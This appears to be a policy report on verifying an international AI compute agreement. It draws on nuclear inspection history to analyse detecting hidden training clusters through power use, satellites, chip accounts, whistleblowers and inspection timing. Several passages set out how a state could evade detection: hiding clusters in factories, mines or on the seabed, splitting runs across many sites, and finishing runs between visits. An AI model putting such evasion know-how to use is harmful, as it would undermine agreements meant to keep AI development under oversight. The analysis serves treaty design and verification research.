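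The network device that Cankaya and colleagues designed lets inspectors collect the evidence without needing a processor that both sides trust. Like the bubble detectors, it relies on simple physics where it can. It also controls when it sends each hash, because the timing could otherwise carry a hidden message to the inspectors.

This still requires a trusted place to check the data. Cankaya and colleagues leave the checking to a separate facility and don't try to solve how to guard it. For the reference agreement, that facility looks like the hardest part to build, and it would make sense to start with a pilot that checks a model whose weights are already public. A leak would then do little harm, and each side could try to break the system before trusting it with anything valuable.

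### Why AI secrets are harder to protect

Baker is fairly optimistic that secrecy concerns can be managed. Nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and Washington and Moscow exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases. They also let inspectors work close to sensitive equipment. If engineers can develop secure ways to inspect chips, Baker expects the remaining concerns to be no worse than the ones states have already accepted.

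That is plausible for the locations of data centers, but less so for their contents. Unlike an inspector who has only seen a missile, someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself and can start using it at once. The developer may not notice the theft.

Algorithms are even easier to steal than model weights because an engineer might be able to explain one in a few sentences. A method that makes training three times more efficient could be worth as much to a rival as tripling its stock of chips. Limiting how much data leaves the building protects weights much better than it protects algorithms. Inspectors might also remember an algorithm, so it would be safer if they never saw the code.

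The secrets also belong mostly to companies. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about protecting their armed forces and then about protecting their economies. In AI, these goals are hard to separate. A better training method could help a company win customers and help its government analyse intelligence, so exposing it would be both a commercial and a military setback. Governments may therefore resist disclosures they would accept as an ordinary business risk in another industry.

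### When harmless data stop being harmless

Daley argues that data that look safe to share may become revealing. Routine reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine them with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when the next model will be ready. AI improves this kind of analysis, and a rival can keep old data until it has better tools. These improvements can therefore make states less willing to share data, even though they also help inspectors find hidden training runs.

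Better analysis can make an agreement harder to reach, depending on how the parties use it. If inspectors collect the same data as before, they learn more about everything, including things they have no right to know. They could instead collect less data and keep the same chance of detection. Satellites improved intelligence on many kinds of military activity during the Cold War, but they also made it possible to limit missiles without inspections. Daley's warning applies most strongly to data that inspectors have already stored, because nobody can renegotiate how much those data reveal.

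Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they don't need. The inspected state should also be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley says it is still conjecture whether AI monitoring can meet this requirement against a determined state.

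The warhead test comes closest to meeting the requirement. When the host is honest, the inspector could have predicted the result, so it contains no extra information to filter out. A trusted data center that reports "yes, this matches the declaration" could also come close. It should report at fixed times, whether or not anything has happened, because the timing of a report can reveal when a laboratory is busy.

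A power meter that sent every reading to the other country would reveal too much, but it could analyse the readings on site, report only an alarm, and erase the rest. This raises the double trust problem again, though with a simpler device than an AI chip, because the host would need a way to confirm that the meter had sent nothing else, and the inspectors would need to know that nobody had altered it.

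A chip registry can't meet the requirement in full. Inspectors can't check that 100,000 chips are at a site without learning that the site has about 100,000 chips. The reference agreement also requires states to announce large runs in advance, which reveals part of their training schedule by design. States that consider this information too sensitive to share won't be able to sign, however good the technology is.

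False alarms also put secrets at risk, because an innocent operator may have to reveal more to clear its name. The day-long power test described earlier is designed to raise one false alarm a day per 1,000 innocent data centers. At that rate, 100 innocent data centers would have about 36 false alarms a year, each followed by questions about what was running. The parties should agree in advance on what inspectors may ask after an alarm and send the operator's records to the trusted data center, so that the inspectors still receive only a yes or no.

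## Finding facilities that were never declared

A power meter or a trusted data center can only check a site that inspectors know about. A state that wanted to break the reference agreement could put its chips in a building it never declared. Iraq did much the same with uranium in the 1980s, and the IAEA missed it despite regularly inspecting the country.

### How inspectors missed Iraq's bomb programme

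Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. Its declared material was mostly reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Inspectors usually came twice a year, checked the fuel and found it all there.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha, and the Iraqi government then began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Its main method used huge electromagnets to separate the isotopes. The United States had used this method in the 1940s and abandoned it as wasteful, so few outsiders were looking for it. Some of the research took place in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which were close to the fuel that inspectors were counting but which the inspectors had no right to enter.

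Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered only after the country lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. That June, a team photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away magnets used to enrich uranium while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Baker judges that Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections in place before the war.

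The inspectors had done what their agreement required. When governments negotiated these agreements in the early 1970s, they worried mainly about advanced countries such as West Germany and Japan taking nuclear material from civilian plants. Most other states seemed unable to build a secret enrichment plant, and finding one seemed a job for spies. The countries that expected to receive most of the inspections also wanted to protect their commercial secrets, so routine visits covered only agreed points in declared facilities. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but doing so came close to a public accusation, and it almost never did.

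Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI and found that they, too, paid more attention to controlling known chips than to finding hidden ones. Six would use satellites, five would protect whistleblowers, and only one mentioned sensors for detecting underground sites.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

In May 1997, the IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to sign. A state that signs has to declare its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research, its factories for centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. This gives inspectors more to cross-check. For example, they can ask why a state has a centrifuge factory but no enrichment plant for it to supply. South Korea brought its protocol into force in February 2004, and that August it admitted that government scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in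 2000.

Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice. They normally must give 24 hours' warning, but two hours is enough for a building on a nuclear site they are already visiting. Under that rule, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the other buildings the same day. Away from nuclear sites, they usually need a specific question to resolve, though Baker notes that such a visit is politically much easier to request than a special inspection.

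Environmental sampling has probably added the most to inspectors' ability to find undeclared facilities. Work with uranium sheds particles too small to see, and cleaning rarely removes them all. An inspector wipes surfaces with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in single particles. Even a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about ten billion uranium atoms, enough to measure. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. If a state has declared enrichment up to 5 per cent and a particle is 60 per cent uranium-235, the state has to explain where the particle came from.

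For several months in 2003, Iran stopped IAEA inspectors from taking samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, while it renovated the building. When the inspectors were able to take swabs, they still found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and the IAEA's later work on Pakistani parts largely supported this. The particles were therefore evidence of secret centrifuge work, but they didn't prove that Iran had made highly enriched uranium itself.

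### What the record shows

The best-known secret programmes came to light in different ways, but routine inspection of declared sites exposed none of them:

| State | What it hid | How it came to light | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment in the 1980s | Inspections after the 1991 war | Did not exist yet |
| Iran | Enrichment plant at Natanz | An exile group announced it in 2002 | Not signed |
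| Libya | Centrifuges and bomb designs | Intelligence on its suppliers and talks with Washington and London, 2003 | Not signed |
| Syria | A reactor in the eastern desert | Intelligence; Israel bombed it in 2007 | Not signed |
| Iran | Enrichment plant at Fordow | American, British and French intelligence, 2009 | Iran stopped applying it in 2006 |

Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Typically an intelligence service identifies a site, and the inspectors try to establish what happened there. In September 2018, for example, Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. Its contents were gone by the time inspectors took samples in February 2019, but the samples contained particles of processed uranium.

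Tips can also be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors found no evidence of this, and the claim turned out to be false. Photographs can mislead too. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) describes a round concrete foundation in Iran that looked like the start of a reactor but turned out to be for a hotel.

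Baker finds no known major failure of safeguards where a state had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. But there have been at most a few known attempts to cheat under them. If there had been three, a system that catches only 37 per cent of attempts would still catch all three about one time in 20, because 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. A programme that stayed secret wouldn't appear in the record. States that plan to cheat can also stay out of the protocol, as Syria did. Even the older system looks a little better than its reputation, since Baker notes that every programme it missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

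### The power a hidden cluster needs

A hidden cluster leaves no uranium dust, but it does need a lot of electricity. As a rough estimate,

site power = number of chips × power per chip × cooling factor

A rack of Nvidia's GB200 system has 72 chips and draws about 130 kW, or 1.8 kW per chip. If cooling and electrical losses add 20 per cent, 10,000 chips need about 22 MW and 100,000 need about 220 MW. The older H100 needs a similar amount of power per chip. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, including servers and network. Adding the same 20 per cent brings that to 180 MW.

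A paper mill can easily use 22 MW. An aluminium smelter uses about 14 MWh to make a tonne of metal, so one producing 250,000 tonnes a year draws about 400 MW, nearly twice as much as the larger cluster. Cryptocurrency mines resemble AI data centres even more closely because they are also buildings full of computers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average is 75 MW, and the largest reach 500 MW.

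Utility records would show that a data center's demand hardly changes between day and night, but the same is true of smelters, cold stores and crypto mines. Inspectors also need the electricity company's help, and the state under suspicion may own the company. An operator that generates its own power may not appear in the records.

Power use will also become a weaker sign of an undeclared facility as chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a Google site in Nebraska has computing capacity equal to about 199,000 H100s and uses 237 MW for its computers, or 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents running on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each. At that rate, a cluster equal to 10,000 H100s would need only 4.4 MW before cooling.

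### What satellites can recognise

From above, a data center looks like a plain building with a lot of cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compared sites of different sizes, assuming nobody was trying to hide them. The power figures in the table leave out cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Other data centers, some factories |
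| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

At the largest of these sizes, the cooling equipment looks out of place. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

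The smallest site that satellites can reliably find seems to be about 10 MW, but this comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer. His image classifier found every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and more analysts. Even so, a site near the limit of detection could train a model that reaches the EU's threshold in about a month, using 10,000 of the chips in the earlier example.

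Recognising a building as a data center doesn't show that it is used for AI. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, and may not even distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. Infrared images could help, because a working data center stays in a narrow temperature range all day. The satellite company SatVu says its thermal images can show activity day and night at 3.5-metre resolution, according to DataCentreNews UK. But the company also wants to sell the images for monitoring blast furnaces and cement kilns, which give off heat around the clock too.

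Images work better alongside other records. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an entry in which Epoch AI inferred that 110,000 GB200 chips were running at one site, partly because the turbines looked connected and partly because of posts by Elon Musk. But public statements are not enough on their own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of two sites, in Ajman and Memphis, and found that they didn't match. A government hiding a cluster would make no announcements and apply for no public permits, so much of the evidence Epoch AI relies on would not exist.

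Construction is easier to see than operation because it brings earthworks, new power lines and heavy equipment. Satellites pass over regularly, so analysts can check old images once they suspect a site. These images won't help much with a cluster installed in an existing factory, where deliveries look ordinary and the power supply is already there. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them.

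### Under the sea or under the ground

Some people have suggested that a state could hide a cluster in sealed capsules on the seabed. Microsoft ran 864 servers this way off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company operates capsules off Hainan. Teague and colleagues estimated how much 100,000 H100-equivalents would warm the water around them:

ΔT = P / (C × v × w × d)

P is the heat released, C the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree (about 4 million joules), v the speed of the current, w the width of the cluster, and d the depth of water that mixes. With 200 MW of heat, a current of 0.17 metres a second, a width of 100 metres and 10 metres of mixing, the water warms by about 0.3°C, which is within the natural variation of the sea surface. In a calm lake the rise could be between 0.7 and 2.4°C, which would be much easier to detect.

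Listening isn't much better. The facility's electrical transformers would hum at a steady pitch, but so do ships, wind farms and pumping stations. A floating microphone would also have to be within about 5 to 20 km of the facility, which usually means inside the suspected state's territorial waters.

Installing a cluster on the seabed would be harder to hide. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the power cables that such a cluster needs. Maintenance would be a bigger problem for the operator, because hardware needs frequent repairs during large training runs and faulty parts would be hard to replace underwater. Teague and colleagues consider a mine or a disguised industrial building much more likely, which seems right.

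Compressors and fans at an underground site make the ground vibrate, and sensors can pick this up where no camera can see. But the sensors have to be near the site, and damping the machinery might hide the vibration. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American intelligence guidance that treats this kind of sensing as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a whole country.

### Purchases

An undeclared facility needs chips, and chip accounts should show roughly how many are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten think that number could eventually be narrowed to about a million worldwide. That would limit the total size of hidden clusters but not rule them out, because a million chips is enough for ten sites of 100,000.

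A cluster also needs chillers, transformers and thousands of cables. Teague and colleagues cite a design for 8,192 chips that uses 292 network switches. Suppliers' records could show such an order going to a company with no known data center, even if the cluster is much too small for a satellite to recognise. But cloud companies buy the same equipment, and a state can order through a front company or use domestic suppliers. Baker and colleagues therefore treat supplier records as a supplement to stronger evidence.

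### Staff and whistleblowers

The staff of a disguised building still know what they are working on. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with contributing to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 with Llama 3, and Google credited 1,254 with Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues' count. These lists probably leave out many others, such as the people who build and maintain the data centers.

If each of n people has an independent chance p of telling inspectors about a violation, the chance that at least one does so is

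1 − (1 − p)^n

The number of people who understand what an undeclared facility is for matters more to finding it than the size of the building. If 287 people know and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 94 per cent. With 30 people, it is 26 per cent.

The assumption that staff act independently makes the method look more effective than it is. A government can discourage everyone from reporting at once by choosing loyal staff, watching them, and threatening their families. Thousands of people worked on Iraq's secret nuclear programme for most of a decade without exposing it to the IAEA. Teams may also shrink as AI systems do more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could report a site. Staff who don't know that a site is undeclared won't realise there is anything to report.

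Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared and having them meet inspectors regularly in person, so that a request to talk wouldn't attract attention. Rewards and anonymous reporting channels would also help. Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their accounts, keeping to an agreed list of topics to protect other secrets. These measures could start quickly because they need no new technology. But a government intent on cheating could coach the people inspectors meet and keep the others away.

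A foreign intelligence service may recruit someone inside the project, intercept messages or break into a computer, all without permission. The think tank IFP recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation. Intercepting a cluster's traffic from outside would reveal little, because most of the data chips exchange during training never leaves the building. Evidence from spies is also hard to show other governments without exposing the source, so it is most useful for choosing where inspectors should look.

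### Nothing to swab

Inspectors at Turquzabad found particles that the uranium had left behind, but a finished computation leaves no similar trace. The heat disperses, and the operator can erase the weights or carry them away on a drive. An inspector who arrives a month after the chips have gone will find an empty hall with an unusually large power supply and a lot of cooling. That is suspicious, but a vacated crypto mine would look much the same.

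The best evidence of an undeclared facility is the chips themselves. If states have to register every covered chip, finding thousands of unregistered ones in a warehouse proves a violation, whatever they were computing. Inspectors must arrive while the chips are still in the building, so short notice matters more than it did for uranium. At eight chips to a server, 10,000 H100s fill 1,250 servers of about 130 kg each, or more than 160 tonnes of equipment. An operator could erase the record of what the chips had computed in minutes, but would find it difficult to move that much equipment unnoticed within 24 hours if satellites or inspectors were watching the exits.

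Logs inside the chips might preserve some of that record. However, a state hiding a cluster is unlikely to leave trustworthy logging on, and destroying the chips would also destroy the logs.

Inspectors could also look for the effects of an undeclared model, such as an unexplained run of scientific results or a new kind of cyberattack, much as sensor stations detect a nuclear test after the explosion. But by the time the effects were obvious, it would be too late for a warning. A state could also keep its model for internal research, and an impressive result doesn't show which model produced it or how large the training run was.

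### Training spread over many sites

A state might also divide a training run among several smaller sites. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo, a method that needs far less communication than ordinary training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups average their changes.

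Developers have used methods of this kind to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, according to Ansari, and one run exchanged results only every 38 minutes instead of about once a second, so ordinary internet connections may be fast enough. But Llama 3.1 has 40 times as many parameters, and according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), it is unclear how far these methods can keep up with training in a single large cluster. The paper also distinguishes training across a few data centers from training across many small machines. Each data center may be big enough to recognise by satellite, but the small machines almost certainly won't be.

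A state that splits a training run across more sites gives inspectors more places to find. If a run uses ten sites and inspectors have an independent 20 per cent chance of finding each, they have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it uses 100 sites and the chance for each falls to 2 per cent, the chance of finding at least one is still 87 per cent. At 1 per cent for each, it drops to 63 per cent. The state therefore gains little unless the chance of finding each site falls faster than the number of sites rises. Finding one site may not prove much, though, because a small group of chips could have an innocent purpose and inspectors would need to connect it to the rest.

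MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) looks at a much stricter agreement than the reference agreement. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, proposes that states register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. One of its researchers simulated how somebody could evade this rule with many unregistered groups of chips, and MIRI then added a limit on the memory in each group. It estimates that this limit would nearly double the cost of evasion and require five times as many sites. The network would then have tens of thousands of sites, all needing visits from technicians who might reveal the operation. These figures are extrapolated from small experiments, and the full report had not appeared when MIRI published its summary in April 2026.

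The same problem affects the use of finished models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), many small sites running models could together use as much compute as one frontier deployment, with each site too small to detect. Ansari reports a broader objection from the scholar Milton Mueller, who regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing that nobody could realistically control. Ansari thinks large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

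However, spreading out a run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and less efficient communication may increase that number. Baker and colleagues therefore expect chip tracking and whistleblowers to remain useful when satellites and site inspections do not. Tracking would fail if developers could train frontier models on thousands of consumer graphics cards, which the proposed registries leave out. Inspectors would then have to rely mostly on the people involved.

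## How certain and how early detection must be

Satellites, chip accounts and whistleblowers could make detection of a hidden training run likely, but not certain. Governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept and how soon they need to detect a violation, as negotiators did with nuclear tests.

### Three inspections or seven

From 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet Union regarded more than a few visits a year as spying.

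According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three, then withdrew the offer in 1961. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted inspections again. He believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four a year would be enough. Kennedy replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, already fewer than the twelve to twenty Washington had wanted. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Dean had held the conversations without an interpreter.

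By February 1963, the United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections a year. In April, the United States and Britain proposed about 30 inspections spread over seven years, according to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three a year in July, and the treaty signed that August did not ban underground tests.

Suppose seismometers recorded 70 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose at random which to visit. Three visits would give them a 20 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven visits a 42 per cent chance. Real inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors. But no calculation shows that 20 per cent is too little and 42 per cent is enough. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, calls both numbers political judgements about how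 much uncertainty a government should accept.

Scientific evidence did matter. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued in 1963 that advances in seismology had made the American demand look unwarranted. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought even automatic recording stations inside the Soviet Union wouldn't replace inspections, because Americans knew too little about Soviet earthquakes.

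The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) compares deterring violations to enforcing a treaty that keeps two countries on opposite banks of a frozen river. How thin the ice must be to stop someone crossing depends on how deep the water is and what is on the other side. Holding out for more certain detection also has a drawback. The 1963 treaty ended its parties' tests in the atmosphere, but the office found no decline in the total number of tests.

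### A limit that could only be estimated

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is the nearest precedent for a compute threshold, because it limited a quantity that the other side had to estimate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Seismology had little to do with the choice of the 150-kiloton limit. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), one negotiator recalls that his delegation left the number to the two leaders. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the proposal to 150 because the defense secretary insisted on at least that much. Stations outside the testing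 country could have monitored any of these limits.

To estimate a yield, seismologists measure the ground waves at many stations, correct for distance, and average the results into a magnitude. They convert this with

M = A + B × log Y + bias correction

where M is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. A and B come from explosions of known yield, and the bias correction allows for differences in the rock under each test site. The US government kept its values for A and B secret. If B is 0.75, a plausible value for illustration, an error of only 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by 36 per cent.

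In 1974, American estimates were considered accurate to within a factor of two. For an explosion of exactly 150 kilotons, this means that 95 per cent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300. Half would be above 150, so a state that tested right at the limit would appear to break it half the time. Any rule for making accusations therefore has to trade false alarms against missed violations, as these calculations for single tests show:

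| Accuse if the estimate is above | Chance of accusing a legal 150-kiloton test | Chance of missing a 300-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | 50% | 2.5% |
| 200 kilotons | 21% | 13% |
| 250 kilotons | 7% | 30% |
| 300 kilotons | 2.5% | 50% |

A state that cheats repeatedly is much more likely to be caught. Even under the most lenient rule in the table, five tests at 300 kilotons have only a 3 per cent chance of all escaping detection. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that a cheat can't exploit random error, because a 300-kiloton test is as likely to look like 600 as like 150. Systematic error is more dangerous, because a state that knew its rival always underestimated its tests could safely exceed the limit by the amount of the underestimate.

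### The rock under Nevada

A systematic error made Soviet tests look too big. The United States had derived its formula for estimating explosive yield from its own explosions in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves, while the colder rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well.

The Office of Technology Assessment puts the difference at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. With B at 0.75, that would make a Soviet explosion look 2.5 to 3.4 times its real size. American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island.

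The two countries began observing the limit in 1976, and the US Air Force soon reported Soviet tests well above it. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because it didn't want to miss a violation. In the example, a 150-kiloton test would still look like about 260 kilotons after half the correction. The government raised the correction several times over the next decade.

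Between 1981 and 1990, US officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as established. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed incorrect claims of cheating on a failure to account properly for geology. The Office of Technology Assessment found that only about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests, depending on the method, had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. About as many American tests came out above the limit when analysts measured them the same way. Random error would produce this pattern even if both countries complied.

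Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who opposed a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for an environmental group that had arranged its own seismic monitoring in the Soviet Union. But a former Pentagon official also wrote in 1988 that some in the government welcomed the limitations of their preferred measuring method because these would slow progress towards a ban.

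The standard of proof rose, even though the measurements had not become less accurate. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty, or about 2.5 by the stricter definition used later. The Reagan administration considered this inadequate and promoted a method that it said was accurate to a factor of 1.3. Its officials argued that an illegal test at 300 or 450 kilotons would now be more useful because Soviet warheads had become smaller.

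### Measuring each other's explosions

The Reagan administration's preferred method, called CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast it shortened indicated the yield. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each invited the other to measure an explosion at its test site.

In Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons for an American bomb, which looked like a violation. The Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140, the planned yield. The CORRTEX readings were still within the method's stated error. For the explosion in Kazakhstan, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with leading to the treaty's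 ratification in December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed.

An explosion of known yield shows how well the local rock transmits energy, which helps calibrate seismic estimates of other explosions' yields. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this calibration the most important way to reduce the error in those estimates, and thought that calibration and newer methods together could bring the error close to a factor of 1.3.

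Inspectors estimating compute face a similar problem, because they have to assume what share of top speed the chips achieve. If they assume 40 per cent and a rival's chips manage 30, they will overestimate its compute by a third. The two countries could calibrate their estimates by running an agreed training job on a cluster in each country while both sides watched the meters. They would have to repeat this for new types of chip and different kinds of training.

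Combining independent methods also improves accuracy. Two methods that are each accurate to a factor of two give a combined estimate accurate to a factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5. But if estimates from chip counts and running times all assume the same chip efficiency, an error in that assumption affects every one of them. They aren't independent, even if different inspectors make them.

### Listening for North Korea

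Baker found no known major failure in the record of the sensor network built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017. The first yielded less than a kiloton. Seismic stations picked it up the same day, and about two weeks later a station in Canada detected radioactive xenon from it. The network found no radioactive gas from the 2009 test, and it took nearly two months to find any from the 2013 test.

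Nobody had calibrated the North Korean site, however, and published estimates of the 2017 test's yield differed by a factor of more than two, from roughly 100 to more than 250 kilotons. North Korea also announced its tests, so the network's record there is little evidence of how well it would catch a state trying to hide one. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that seismologists could monitor tests above 10 kilotons with high confidence even if a state tried this, but not tests below 1 or 2 kilotons.

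It suggested starting with a limit of 10 kilotons, building a network designed for the 1-to-2-kiloton range, and lowering the limit once that network had been shown to work. An AI agreement could likewise start with training runs that need clusters large enough to recognise from above. The threshold may have to fall when algorithms improve, and the parties would install the equipment for checking smaller runs before it did.

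### How fast material becomes a weapon

The IAEA's inspection schedule depends on how much work remains before a material can go into a bomb. The agency has traditionally aimed to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month. The goal is three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, because a state would first have to extract it, and a year for low-enriched and natural uranium, because they need further enrichment.

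These intervals are a compromise between how fast a state could make a bomb and how much inspections cost. The IAEA assumes that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, so even monthly inspections could come too late.

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped obeying the rules. The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, for ten years. It cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to 5,060 of an old type. Making a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and each of these machines performs a little under one unit a year:

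5,000 / (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 years

Iran could have gone faster by starting with partly enriched uranium, so the agreement also capped its stock of that material at 300 kg. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded both limits. While the limits held, they gave other governments time to respond if inspectors detected a violation promptly.

### How long a secret run takes

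The calculation for a secret training run is very similar:

T = C / (N × f × u)

T is the time in seconds, C the total compute, N the number of chips, f the top speed of each chip, and u the share of that speed it achieves. For a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second, with 40 per cent use, 10,000 chips need about 290 days:

10^26 / (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 25 million seconds

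The last column of the table shows how long the same capability would take to train after two years if algorithms became three times more efficient each year.

| Chips | 10^26 FLOP today | Same capability in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 32 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days |

Starting from a partly trained model shortens the time needed to reach 10^26 FLOP, much as starting from partly enriched uranium shortens the time needed to make weapons-grade material. A state that already has a legal model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP needs only another 2 × 10^25. With 10,000 chips, that takes 58 days, compared with 290 days from scratch.

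If inspectors visit on a fixed monthly schedule, an operator with 100,000 chips can start a run after one visit and finish it before the next. Surprise visits are better. If they occur at random with an average gap of I days, the chance of at least one visit during a run of T days is

1 − e^(−T/I)

Under Baker's estimate of the inspection burden, inspectors could visit each large data center about three times a year. That would give them a 91 per cent chance of visiting during the 290-day run, but only a 21 per cent chance during the 29-day run. Weekly visits would raise the chance for the shorter run to 98 per cent, but would require more than 17 times as many inspections, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the run.

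It therefore makes sense to check larger clusters more often. Clusters of 100,000 chips need instruments that report about once a day, while occasional visits may be enough for a site with 1,000. These intervals would have to shorten as chips and algorithms improve, unless the agreement also limited the size of clusters.

The delay between raising a suspicion and entering the building also matters. Under the Iran agreement, a dispute over access to a suspected site could last up to 24 days. Uranium particles would probably still be there after that long, but a 29-day training run could be mostly finished. An AI agreement would need to settle access disputes within days, or at least let inspectors watch the exits and the power supply while the two governments argued.

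Governments get more warning of a hidden cluster if inspectors start looking before training begins. A state must first collect the chips, then prepare a building and connect the power, which may take months. If a chip check during that time finds 100,000 missing, governments have longer to react than if they detect the training run when it is half finished.

### Alarms and safety margins

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. The daily power test that Kimpson and colleagues simulated would raise about 36 a year across 100 innocent data centers. If a secret run started at one of these sites once every five years, only about one alarm in 180 would be the first sign of a violation, so accusing a site after every alarm would nearly always be wrong.

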